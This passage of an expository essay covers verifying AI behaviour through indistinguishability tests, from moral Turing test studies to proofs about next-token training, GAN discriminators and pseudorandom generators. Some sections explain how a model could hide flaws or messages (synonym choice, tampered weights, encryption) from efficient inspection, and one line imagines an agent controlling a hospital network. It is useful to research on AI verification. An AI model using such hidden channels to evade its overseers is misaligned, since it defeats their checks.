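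For over two decades the test was mostly a thought experiment. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) then ran a version with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. They kept the best student answer for each act, and GPT-4 answered each question once. First, 286 US adults compared the answers in pairs without being told that a computer had written any of them. Only seven guessed that some of the authors weren't human.

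In this blind comparison, participants preferred GPT-4's answers. Their median rating for overall quality was −1.4, on a scale from −10 (the computer's answer is better every time) to +10 (the human's is). They rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, virtuous, fair and trustworthy, but no more compassionate. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time across the ten pairs, an advantage of roughly 0.42. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the quality of GPT-4's answers helped participants identify them.

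The target in this experiment was a set of hand-picked undergraduate answers, a modest standard. Danica Dillion and colleagues later used a stronger one. The Decoder reports that they had 900 people rate advice on 50 ethical dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*' ethics column. GPT-4o scored higher than Appiah on almost every measure, including moral correctness and trustworthiness, and matched him on nuance.

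These ratings show what readers find convincing. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept harmful moral guidance because it seems so good, and a comparative test with untrained judges would reward such guidance. But Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that participants were biased against answers they believed came from a machine, which is a good reason to collect quality ratings before mentioning computers.

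Ten answers are also a very small sample of a model's moral behaviour. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really? (2026)* tested several OpenAI models on variants of a dilemma in which pushing one person off a footbridge would save others. On variants that described the scenario, reasoning models endorsed pushing 43–71% of the time, while the other models never did. An earlier study's prompt had understated this difference by an order of magnitude, perhaps because its wording triggered refusals.

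### Looking only at differences that matter

When Aharoni and colleagues asked participants what distinguished GPT-4's answers, 70% pointed to word choice and 70% to length, neither of which has much to do with morality. The researchers had tried to reduce such clues by limiting GPT-4 to 600 characters, correcting grammar and deleting phrases like "In my opinion", but its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

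A verifier can go further and show the discriminator only the features that matter to the verifier's norms. It might replace each medical answer with a short record of the treatment recommended, the risks mentioned and whether the patient's consent was sought. A model with an unusual style can then pass, and any advantage the discriminator still has is evidence about the model's conduct.

But the transfer bound now covers only properties that a checker can compute from the record. Flattery and emotional pressure depend largely on wording, so the record may omit them, along with any message hidden in the choice of synonyms. The procedure that writes the records can also make mistakes, such as correcting a wrong dose without noting the change.

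Deciding what belongs in the record is a moral skill that models may lack. *Discerning What Matters* (Snoswell and Lazar, 2025) reports two experiments comparing six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard vignettes, where the morally important facts are already picked out, the models generally did better than the non-experts. The second experiment mixed those facts with irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than humans at finding them. A verifier who tests only with standard vignettes would miss this weakness, and one who uses such a model to write the records may leave out the facts that matter most.

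Crude summary statistics can hide moral differences too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology (2025)* describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. But adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation, so a model could be more lenient than people by the same amount on every scenario and still have a correlation of 1.

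Some differences clearly concern norms without showing which side is better. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to spare. People favored sparing law-abiding pedestrians over law-breaking ones by about 40 percentage points, and most models in the GPT-4o family did so by about 80. In a straight choice between the two groups, these margins correspond to people sparing the law-abiding group about 70% of the time and the models about 90%, so a discriminator given one choice has an advantage of about 0.2. The models also gave less weight to age than people did. A two-sided test counts both differences against the models, while a one-sided test requires somebody to decide how much obeying the law should count when lives are at stake.

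### Whether alignment has a target at all

Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that any search for a target will fall short. Engineers certify a medical device by measuring how far it deviates from a specified target and checking that the deviation stays below a justified threshold. Agarwal holds that nobody can do this for alignment, because it has no agreed scoring formula, target distribution over outputs, or set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Agarwal also argues that further research won't fill this gap, because alignment depends on human values and intentions that resist complete formalisation. On this view, preference scores and benchmarks are proxies for something undefined, and "99% aligned" has no meaning.

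Sampling a target avoids part of this problem. The bank's loan officers define a distribution over decisions even though nobody can write it down as a formula. A discriminator's advantage measures how far the model deviates from that distribution, and the bank can choose ε according to what a bad decision costs. The claim that the model behaves like these officers is then well defined. People still have to judge whether the officers deserve trust, as employers and licensing boards routinely do. Agarwal's argument gives good reason to think that nobody can turn this judgement into a proof, but it doesn't make the judgement unreasonable.

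Agarwal also states a theorem that, even with a formal target, no verification procedure can be reliable, cover all inputs and run in reasonable time all at once. As stated, its conditions conflict. One requires alignment to depend only on input–output behaviour, and another requires that two systems with identical behaviour can differ in alignment. The combined theorem therefore adds little, although older results it draws on, such as the computational hardness of verifying neural networks, hold independently.

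Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that human values don't define a unique, fixed target, because people disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly under the influence of AI. If loan officers start to copy the model's habits, for example, the two become harder to tell apart even though the model hasn't improved. A verifier can guard against this by keeping samples of the officers' decisions from before the model was in use.

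However, old samples go out of date. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. If a new pathogen is later found to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help may become dangerous. An archive of expert answers from before the discovery would then be a poor target for questions about that protein.

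Großmann discusses a reply by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. A panel's specification could come from such a process. Großmann finds their proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but points out that somebody then has to define a fair process.

The verifier needs much less agreement for a partial claim, because people with very different values can agree that a model shouldn't forge medical records or hand out recipes for nerve gas. Agarwal accepts that, for a stated requirement and distribution of inputs, testing can put an upper bound on the probability of failure at a stated level of confidence. The bounds for separate harms can be added, so if each of ten listed harms has a probability of at most 0.001 per answer, the probability that an answer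 contains any of them is at most 0.01. The verifier can defend that claim without settling what perfect alignment would be, provided it publishes the list.

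## Training that makes a model indistinguishable from its data

Whichever target a verifier chooses, it needs a reason to believe that no discriminator in the class succeeds, including those nobody has tried. Goldwasser and Micali had such a reason because they built their cipher around a hard problem. Training may be another reason. Developers train language models to predict text, and the better a model predicts a body of text, the harder it is to tell the model's own writing from that text, which has been proved under some strong assumptions.

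### Yao's argument

The link between prediction and indistinguishability goes back to Yao's work on random number generators. Anyone who can predict a generator's next bit better than chance can distinguish its output from coin tosses by counting how many predictions are correct. Yao proved the less obvious converse, that any successful discriminator, however it works, can be turned into a next-bit predictor that beats chance.

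Suppose a discriminator D reads *k* bits and has an advantage of δ in telling a generator's output from coin tosses. As in the hybrid argument, line up *k* + 1 sequences. The first consists entirely of coin tosses, and each later one takes one more bit from the generator, starting from the left. From the first sequence to the last, the probability that D outputs 1 rises by δ. At some position *i*, therefore, it rises by at least δ/*k* when a generated bit replaces a coin toss. The predictor for bit *i* works like this:

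1. Read the generator's first *i* − 1 bits.
2. Toss a coin for a provisional guess at bit *i*, and toss more coins to fill the remaining positions.
3. Run D on the result. If D outputs 1, meaning "generator", keep the guess. Otherwise switch to the other bit.

D outputs 1 with probability *u* when the provisional guess is right and with probability *w* when it is wrong. The final prediction is therefore right with probability ½·u + ½·(1 − w) = ½ + (u − w)/2. Since a coin toss is right half the time, (u − w)/2 is exactly the rise at position *i*, so the predictor succeeds with probability at least ½ + δ/*k*. For example, if D has an advantage of 0.1 on 100 bits, a predictor can guess one of those bits correctly at least 50.1% of the time. So if no predictor can do that well on any bit, no discriminator has an advantage of 0.1.

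### Turning a discriminator into a better model

A language model is compared with human text instead of coin tosses, and developers measure its predictions by the log loss. This is the average, over the tokens of the training text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. The loss can't fall below the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. The excess over the entropy, multiplied by the number of tokens *n*, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text and the model. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the divergence per token by the same amount.

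Cao and Vempala prove a counterpart of Yao's result, showing that if a discriminator can tell the model's text from the training text, then a slightly larger model has a lower loss. Their discriminator reads the opening of a genuine document and the next *k* tokens, and its advantage is averaged over every position where the opening could end. Such discriminators can check things that are hard to produce. For example, finding values that make a long logical formula true may be very difficult, but checking proposed values only requires substituting them.

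Suppose a discriminator flags 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the genuine ones, so its advantage α is 0.2. To repair the model, multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−α), which is about 0.82, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The share of flagged continuations falls from 30% to about 26%. That is still too many, but genuine text has become more probable:

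- The multiplication lowers the log-probability of a genuine continuation by 0.2 if the discriminator flags it. It flags 10% of them, so the average loss is 0.02.
- The probabilities now add up to Z = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.82, or about 0.946. Dividing by Z raises every log-probability by 0.056.

The net gain is about 0.036 per continuation. In general, if the discriminator flags a share *a* of the model's continuations and *b* of the genuine ones, the gain is −α*b* − log Z. A little calculus shows that −log Z is at least α*a* − α²/2. The gain is therefore at least α(*a* − *b*) − α²/2, which equals α²/2 because *a* − *b* = α.

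A document's windows of *k* tokens overlap, so they can't all be reweighted at once. Cao and Vempala sort the windows into *k* groups by the remainder when the starting position is divided by *k*, so windows in the same group never overlap. At least one group has an average advantage of α or more, and each group has more than n/2k windows. Reweighting every window in the best group therefore lowers the KL divergence by at least (n/2k) × (α²/2) = α²n/4k, which is α²/4k per token.

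### Why a flat loss rules out every small discriminator

The repaired model is larger than the original because it contains the discriminator. Cao and Vempala work with recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. This design is older than the transformers behind current chatbots. The simplest construction contains two copies of the original network, so its size doubles with each repair. Cao and Vempala's construction duplicates only the memory, and its size grows with the square of the number of repairs.

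A developer can bound the advantage of every discriminator within the size limit by comparing the losses of two models, without finding a discriminator or training one alongside the model, as developers of some image generators do. Suppose the developer trains the best possible model of one size, then the best possible model of a larger size, with enough added capacity for one repair. If some discriminator within the limit had an advantage of α against the smaller model, repairing that model would lower its loss by at least α²/4k, and the repaired model would fit within the larger size. The best larger model must do at least as well. So if the loss falls by less than ε²/4k between the two sizes, every discriminator within the limit has an advantage below ε against the smaller model.

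For *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01/400 = 0.000025 per token. Over a 1,000-token document this adds up to 0.025, so the larger model typically gives the document only about 2.5% more probability than the smaller one.

At most about 460,000 steps up in model size can each lower the loss by 0.000025 or more, because a model that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5, and the loss is never negative. The developer picks a starting size at random from a range of ten times as many steps. With probability at least 0.9, the first step up lowers the loss by less than 0.000025, and the developer has to train only two models.

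The main theorem is that, for any window *k*, any ε, and any limits on the discriminators' size and running time, minimising the loss in this way produces a model that is ε-indistinguishable from the training text to every recurrent discriminator within those limits. The required model size does not depend on document length.

A small KL divergence would also be enough, and it would rule out even discriminators with unlimited computing power. Cao and Vempala show that no discriminator's advantage exceeds √(*k*δ/2), where δ is the excess loss per token. For *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, an excess of 0.0002 would be enough. But nobody can measure the excess, because it is the loss minus the entropy of human text, which is unknown. The flat-loss argument uses only the difference between two losses that a developer can estimate.

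### What the guarantee costs

The model's size grows as k²/ε⁴ times the size of the discriminators (plus *k*). For *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, k²/ε⁴ is 100 million, ignoring constant factors, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. This is a proven upper bound, and a real model may be far smaller.

The running time is much worse. Before choosing each token, the repaired model has to evaluate every possible continuation of *k* tokens. Each step up in size multiplies the permitted running time by 8*k* · *V*^*k*, where *V* is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of two symbols and *k* = 100, that is a factor of about 10³³ per step, so no computer could run the model.

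Some of this extra computation is probably unavoidable. Consider documents of the form "The prime factors of *m* are *p* and *q*". An author can easily write one by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor *m* after writing it, while a discriminator only has to check that the factors are prime and multiply them. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any efficient left-to-right model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from these documents once the numbers are long enough. Much human writing is a bit like this. A scientific abstract, for example, reports the result of an experiment that its authors finished before they started writing.

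The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the lowest loss that any network of the given size could reach. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. A loss that has stopped falling may mean only that gradient descent failed to find a better model. The theorem's loss is an average over the whole distribution of text, not over a finite sample, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents a developer would need. The theorem helps explain why models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs, but it doesn't give a verifier a value of ε for any actual model.

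### Forecasts that efficient tests cannot refute

Indistinguishability can be much less demanding for forecasts, such as the survival estimates that Dwork and colleagues study. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can observe the true chance of survival. Outcome indistinguishability requires only that the tests can't tell simulated outcomes from real ones.

A program can meet this requirement and still be wrong about every patient. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart from their records. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues point out that their methods can therefore produce a model whose errors no efficient inspection will reveal.

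If the discriminators receive only records and outcomes, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multi-accuracy, which means that the average estimate is about right within each of many groups of patients. If they also receive the estimates, it is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means that among the patients in each group who are given a 30% chance of survival, about 30% survive, and likewise for every other estimate.

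The proof for multi-accuracy translates groups into discriminators and back. Each group defines a discriminator that outputs 1 if the patient belongs to the group and survived. Its advantage is the error in the group's average estimate, multiplied by the group's share of all patients. Conversely, every discriminator defines two groups: the patients for whom it outputs 1 when given survival as the outcome, and those for whom it outputs 1 when given death as the outcome. The proof for multicalibration is similar but also sorts patients by their estimates.

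A class of efficient discriminators corresponds to the groups that an efficient procedure can identify. Multicalibration protects all of these groups at once, including those nobody has thought to name. The protection is weaker for small groups, as it is for any rare kind of case.

Ordinary calibration is a much weaker requirement. As Gopalan and Hu note, a program that predicts the overall average for every patient is perfectly calibrated, though it is useless for deciding whom to treat. Multicalibration rules this program out if an efficient procedure can identify a large enough group of patients whose chances clearly differ from the average.

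Dwork and colleagues construct their programs by repeated repair. An auditor looks for a discriminator with an advantage above ε. If there is one, the developer shifts the estimates to reduce its advantage, and the auditor looks again. Each repair brings the estimates closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the process ends after a number of repairs proportional to 1/ε². The size of the finished program depends on the discriminators' access:

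| What the discriminators may see | Size of the program, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Records and outcomes, with or without estimates | s/ε² |
| Estimates for *q* patients of their choice | s·q^(1/ε²) |
| The program's code | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

Here *s* is the size of the discriminators and *d* is the length of a patient's record. Constants also multiply 1/ε² in the exponents. Queries make the program much larger because each repair adds a discriminator that queries the current program up to *q* times, so the new program has to contain up to *q* copies of the old one. No method can avoid this kind of growth, under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks. None of the sizes depends on how complicated the real causes of survival are.

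### Extending the method to generated text

Those results concern yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends them to outcomes with many possible values, such as the next token of a text or the rainfall in all 50 US states. Earlier methods for such outcomes had to go through the tests one by one. The new method handles some infinite collections of tests efficiently, and it works even if an adversary chooses the data.

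The model predicts a token, receives the real one, then predicts the next. The method keeps a running total of past errors as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. At each step it chooses its prediction, partly at random, so that the new error is not expected to point in the arrow's direction, whatever the real token is. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the arrow's length then grows on average by at most a fixed amount per step. After *T* steps the arrow's expected length is therefore at most proportional to √T, and the average error per step to 1/√T.

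In one example, the tests are linear functions of a fixed numerical summary of the text so far, such as an existing language model's internal representation of it. If the summaries and the tests both have size at most 1, the average gap between real and predicted tokens after T tokens is at most 4/√T, which is 0.01 for 160,000 tokens.

The rainfall example shows how much a restricted class of tests can miss. Each day's forecast consists of just 51 possible rainfall patterns, each with a probability. Real rainfall will almost never match any of them exactly, so a discriminator with access to the list of patterns could tell forecast from reality almost immediately. The forecasts pass because the tests use only averages and correlations between pairs of states.

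### Which discriminators training can defeat

Developers can't simply enlarge the class of tests until it contains every efficient test. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) proves that an efficient training procedure can make a model indistinguishable from its data to every test in a class only if the class is learnable, meaning that an efficient procedure can work out any test in it from examples.

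Suppose *g* is chosen secretly from a class of functions that output +1 or −1 on each input, and the target answers "yes" where *g* is +1 and "no" where it is −1. A training procedure sees examples of the target's answers and produces a model that gives each input a probability of "yes". If no function in the class can distinguish the model from the target by more than ε, then *g* can't either. The model's probability can only be too low where *g* is +1 and too high where *g* is −1, so when *g* is the test, the errors all count in the same direction and cannot cancel. The model's probabilities are therefore wrong by at most ε on average. If each probability is rounded to "yes" or "no", at most a fraction 2ε of the answers are wrong, so the training procedure has learned *g* to within that error.

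Pseudorandom functions are easy to compute with a secret key, but no efficient procedure can learn them from examples without it. If they exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient training procedure can guarantee indistinguishability to every efficient discriminator. Cao and Vempala's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes the developer has found the lowest possible loss and puts no limit on the computation this takes.

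Hu and colleagues describe two further differences from cryptography. First, a pseudorandom function can fool discriminators far larger than itself, but when a model must imitate a particular target, there are targets for which a somewhat larger discriminator has an advantage above 1/3 against every model up to a given size. Second, if discriminators can ask for the answer to any input, as anyone typing a prompt into a chatbot can, training may require the target's answer to every input.

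### What the training certifies

If all of Cao and Vempala's assumptions hold, the model resembles its training text over the next *k* tokens, on average over openings drawn from that text. The transfer bound implies that the model will also reproduce the text's checkable faults, such as scams and false medical claims, at close to their original rates.

Serious errors can have little effect on the average. Suppose a model always gets one crucial figure wrong in a contract of 10,000 tokens. At most 100 of the 10,000 windows of 100 tokens contain that figure, so the error gives any discriminator an advantage of at most 0.01, well within ε = 0.1. If one opening in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, whatever the model does after such openings adds at most 0.0001 to any discriminator's advantage. Openings that never occur in the training text have no effect on the advantage, and an instruction to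 an AI agent that has just gained control of a hospital's network may well be one of them.

The openings also always come from the real data. When a model writes an answer of 5,000 tokens, everything after the first 100 follows text that the model wrote itself. The hybrid argument adds up ε = 0.1 over 50 successive windows and gives a bound of 5, which is no limit because an advantage can't exceed 1.

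The guarantee also no longer holds once the model is trained further. Developers usually go on to train a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and complete tasks for a reward, because they want it to behave differently from its training text. If they train it to imitate transcripts of trusted professionals, the same theory applies, with those transcripts as the text and the situations those professionals faced as the openings. Training for reward has no such text, so minimising its loss gives no reason to expect the model to be indistinguishable from any target.

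## Large differences that a limited discriminator misses

Even if a verifier has established that no discriminator in its class has an advantage above 0.1, the total variation distance between the model and the target can be almost 1, its maximum. In that case, some set of texts contains nearly everything the model writes and almost nothing the target writes. The discriminators may miss this difference because they are too small to store the information that separates the two sources. Or a short program could separate them but would take too long to run.

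### Distances defined by a class

The largest advantage that any discriminator in a class F can achieve is itself a measure of how far apart two sources are. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define it as

d_F = the largest value, over all D in F, of | average of D on the model's behaviour − average of D on the target's behaviour |,

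where D may output any number from 0 to 1. A model is ε-indistinguishable from the target for the class F exactly when d_F is at most ε.

The choice of F determines what d_F measures. If F contains every possible discriminator, d_F is the total variation distance. If F contains every function whose output changes by no more than the distance between its inputs, d_F is the Wasserstein distance. If each source's probability is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the minimum average distance one has to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. It gives little weight to trivial differences that total variation distance counts in full. For example, if a model reproduces the target's photographs but makes every pixel imperceptibly brighter, the total variation distance may be 1 while the Wasserstein distance is tiny.

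If F contains the neural networks with at most *p* parameters, Arora and colleagues call d_F the neural net distance. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves that for a class of networks with a single neuron each, d_F is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so even very small networks can in principle detect any difference. But d_F can be tiny for distributions that are very different by standard measures, and a verifier with a finite number of samples can't tell a tiny distance from zero.

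### Too small to hold the list

Suppose a model's only job is to generate 12-character passwords from letters and digits. The target picks every character at random, so it has about 3 × 10²¹ possible passwords. The model's developer instead drew *m* passwords from the target and stored them, and the model returns one of these at random. A fresh password from the target is almost never on the list, so the total variation distance between the model and the target is almost 1. This difference matters in practice because an attacker who obtains the list needs at most *m* guesses.

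Can a network with a million parameters notice? If each parameter takes up 16 bits, a given design allows 2^16,000,000 different networks. We can bound the chance that any of them succeeds:

1. Choose one network before the developer draws the list. Its average output on the list is an average over *m* random draws from the target, so it should be close to its average on the target as a whole. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the two differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²).
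2. Multiply by the number of networks. The probability that at least one of them has an advantage above ε is at most 2^16,000,000 × 2e^(−2mε²).
3. Set ε = 0.1 and *m* = 560 million. The first factor is about e^11,090,000 and the second about e^(−11,200,000), so their product is less than e^(−100,000).

Practically every list of 560 million passwords therefore keeps the advantage of every such network at or below 0.1.

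Arora and colleagues prove a more general theorem that doesn't require rounding the parameters. If the number of samples from each source is at least a constant times *p*·log(*p*/ε)/ε² (the logarithm also depends on how sensitive the networks are to changes in their parameters), then the neural net distance between the two sets of samples is within ε of the distance between the sources, except with probability at most e^(−*p*). So networks with *p* parameters can't distinguish a target from a list of about *p*/ε² of its own samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For *p* = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, *p*/ε² is 100 million. Doubling the number of parameters about doubles the length of the list required.

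Training the discriminator on more data doesn't help, because the bound covers every network of its size, including the best one training could find. A successful discriminator would need to contain the list, or at least a compressed fingerprint of it. The 560 million passwords take up about 5 gigabytes, while the network takes up only 2 megabytes.

The bound only covers discriminators that read one password at a time. A short script that reads 30,000 passwords and looks for repeats will find one in the model's output more than half the time, and almost never in the target's. The hybrid argument allows this because it gives no limit for 30,000 samples when ε is 0.1.

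Removing the limit on discriminator size fails for another reason. An unlimited discriminator can memorise the verifier's samples of the target and so separate them perfectly from the model's samples, even if the two sources are identical. Arora and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance has this problem too. For a bell curve in many dimensions, the distance between the source and a set of its own samples stays above 1.1 for any feasible number of samples. The verifier therefore has to match the size of its discriminators to the number of samples it can collect.

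### Repeated faces

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can show whether this happens in practice. A developer trains one network, the generator, to produce images while training another, the discriminator, to tell those images from real photographs. Training stops when the discriminator does little better than guessing, so a successful generator has in effect passed a distinguishing test.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images GANs can produce. Their test uses the birthday paradox. A group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday, and in general, repeats become likely after about √N draws from N equally likely possibilities. They generated a batch of images, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair was effectively the same picture. If batches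 of size *s* often contain a duplicate, the generator can probably produce no more than about *s*² different images.

| Generator and subject | Batch size at which duplicates were likely | Estimated number of different images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
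| Stacked GAN, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |

The face generators had trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, so two of them produced less variety than their training data. The duplicated faces didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generators hadn't simply memorised the data, and a check for copying would have missed the problem. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs against discriminators of eight sizes. The variety of faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, much as the *p*/ε² bound would suggest.

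These are rough estimates. A generator that produced one particular face 10% of the time would usually fail a test with 20 images, however varied its other faces were, though repeating a face that often would also be a serious fault. The test doesn't work on blurry images, and it was inconclusive for bedroom images because the most similar pairs shared a noise pattern that spoiled about 5% of the images.

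The lack of variety may instead be due to imperfect training rather than the size of the discriminators. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, note that a well-trained discriminator can often still tell a finished GAN's images from real ones. If that holds here, the generators had fooled only the discriminators they trained against. The face experiments show that a model can pass a real distinguishing test while lacking much of the target's variety, but they don't show that every discriminator of that size would have missed the difference.

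Language models have some protection against this fault because developers train them to predict text. A model that could only repeat a stored list would give almost any new text a probability close to zero, so its log loss would be very high. A verifier can check for this by measuring the loss on fresh text from the target if it can see next-token probabilities, or by looking for repeats if it sees only finished answers.

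### More outputs than seeds

A larger discriminator can solve the password problem, because 5 gigabytes is not much storage. Pseudorandom generators are much harder to detect. A pseudorandom generator turns a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a longer string that passes for coin tosses by Yao's standard.

A generator that turns 50 bits into 200 has 2⁵⁰ seeds, about 10¹⁵, so it can produce at most that many different strings. There are 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits, about 10⁶⁰, so the generator can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of them. The total variation distance between its output and true randomness is therefore almost exactly 1, the maximum.

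The best discriminator runs the generator on every seed and outputs 1 if any of them produces the string it was given. A large cluster can do this for a 50-bit seed, which takes up to 10¹⁵ runs, but a 256-bit seed takes up to 10⁷⁷, which will never be feasible. Looking for repeated outputs is also infeasible with a 256-bit seed, because repeats become likely only after about 10³⁸ samples. If the generator is secure, no method that runs in a feasible time will do noticeably better than guessing.

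The password model had to be bigger than the discriminators it fooled, because it contained a list too large for them to store. A pseudorandom generator needs no list and can be a few lines of code.

### Small networks that pass every efficient test

In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) test what they describe as a tacit belief among GAN researchers, that a generator which does as well as possible against all feasible discriminators must have learned the target. They show that quite simple neural networks, like programs cryptographers design to look random, can fool all feasible discriminators while their output distribution remains far from the target. This holds for many targets besides coin tosses.

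Their theorem assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is, and the output is longer than the seed by more than a constant factor. The target can be any distribution that a simple network produces from random numbers, as long as it is diverse, meaning that no list of 2^*m* points comes close to it in Wasserstein distance. Here *m* is the length of the seed. They build the model as follows:

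1. A local generator stretches *m* random bits into a longer string.
2. The model reads blocks of this string as binary fractions, which gives it numbers between 0 and 1.
3. It feeds these numbers into the same network that produces the target from truly random numbers.

No efficient discriminator can tell the model's output from the target. If one could, applying steps 2 and 3 to the local generator's output and then running the discriminator would break the generator. Yet the model has at most 2^*m* possible outputs, so by the definition of diversity it is far from the target. A further step replaces the random bits with the Gaussian noise that GANs normally use.

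The finished model has a fixed number of layers and a size polynomial in *m*. No discriminator network of polynomial size and depth has more than a negligible advantage, provided the discriminator's output doesn't change too sharply when its input changes slightly.

For the generator with 50-bit seeds and 200-bit outputs, at least 97% of all 200-bit strings differ from every possible output in more than 40 places, by a standard counting bound. The number of places in which a string differs from the nearest possible output is therefore always 0 for the generator and usually above 40 for coin tosses. This number is a smooth function of the string and has a simple description, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for long seeds.

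Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with these sizes, using a local generator proposed by Goldreich in which each output bit depends on five randomly chosen seed bits. They trained four networks, with one to four hidden layers, to tell the generator's output from random strings. On fresh data, none did better than a discriminator that always outputs a probability of 50%.

Other discriminators can succeed at this size. There are only 2⁵⁰ seeds, so 40 million outputs will probably include a repeat. That many outputs fit into a gigabyte of memory, so a laptop can distinguish this generator from coin tosses by sorting them and looking for a repeat. The claim about every efficient discriminator depends on the theorem and its assumption, which concern longer seeds.

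Chen and colleagues show that proving the claim without an assumption would be extremely hard. If somebody constructed a generator with enough stretch and proved that even shallow networks only slightly larger than its output couldn't detect it, the proof would imply a result about the limits of shallow circuits, which the researchers describe as a major breakthrough in complexity theory. A verifier who wants a mathematical guarantee about a whole class of discriminators will therefore usually have to accept some unproven assumption.

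### When an undetectable difference matters

Chen and colleagues ask why anyone should care about a difference that no efficient procedure can detect, and suggest that statistical closeness may be too strong a goal. They reason, as in the transfer bound, that a model with only such differences from its target should serve equally well in every efficient application.

For example, the software that runs language models often picks tokens with a pseudorandom generator whose seed is about 64 bits long. From a fresh start, it can then give at most 2⁶⁴ different answers to a prompt. If the model's probabilities imply 500 bits of randomness in a long answer, the distribution of the software's answers is at a total variation distance of nearly 1 from the model's distribution, but nobody minds because no user can tell the two apart.

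The difference matters when someone knows more or can compute more than the discriminators. Someone who knows a password generator's seed can predict every "random" password it produces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, models can provably have hidden flaws that no efficient inspection can find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

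These existence results rule out any general argument from "the model passed every efficient test" to "the model hides nothing", but they don't show how likely it is that a particular model hides something.

### Are the examples too contrived?

Chen and colleagues concede that natural GAN training is quite unlikely to produce their generator, and suggest that the training process may steer networks away from such cases. This seems right for most models, because it is hard to see why gradient descent would arrive at a working pseudorandom generator unless the training data favored one.

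A verifier who relies on this is making an assumption about how the model was produced, which behavioural tests can't check. The assumption is fairly safe if the verifier trained the model, but much less safe if somebody else supplied the weights and might have tampered with them. It also covers only what is in the weights. An AI agent that can run code can call a standard encryption library, so its output can be pseudorandom even if training never put a generator into the network.

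Knowing how a model was built can also make small discriminators much more powerful. Suppose a verifier knows that the model and the target both produce numbers that follow bell curves of the same width, and that only the centres may differ. The best discriminator then checks whether a number lies above the midpoint between the two centres. The verifier can also rule out a model that draws from a stored list of samples, because the outputs of such a model wouldn't follow a bell curve.

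Bai and colleagues develop this idea for GANs. They look for classes of discriminators that are matched to a class of generators, which means that for every generator in the class, a small d_F guarantees a small Wasserstein distance:

- For bell curves in *d* dimensions, discriminators with a single neuron are enough. If the width is the same in every direction, d_F is at least about 1/√*d* of the Wasserstein distance, or a tenth of it for *d* = 100, up to a constant.
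- For invertible neural networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from their output, discriminators of a special design with one more layer than the generator are enough. Here d_F is at least about the square of the Wasserstein distance, so a d_F of 0.01 limits the Wasserstein distance to around 0.1, times factors that depend on the networks.

Unlike unlimited classes, matched discriminators are also small enough to need only a reasonable number of samples. In experiments on artificial data, d_F closely followed the true distance.

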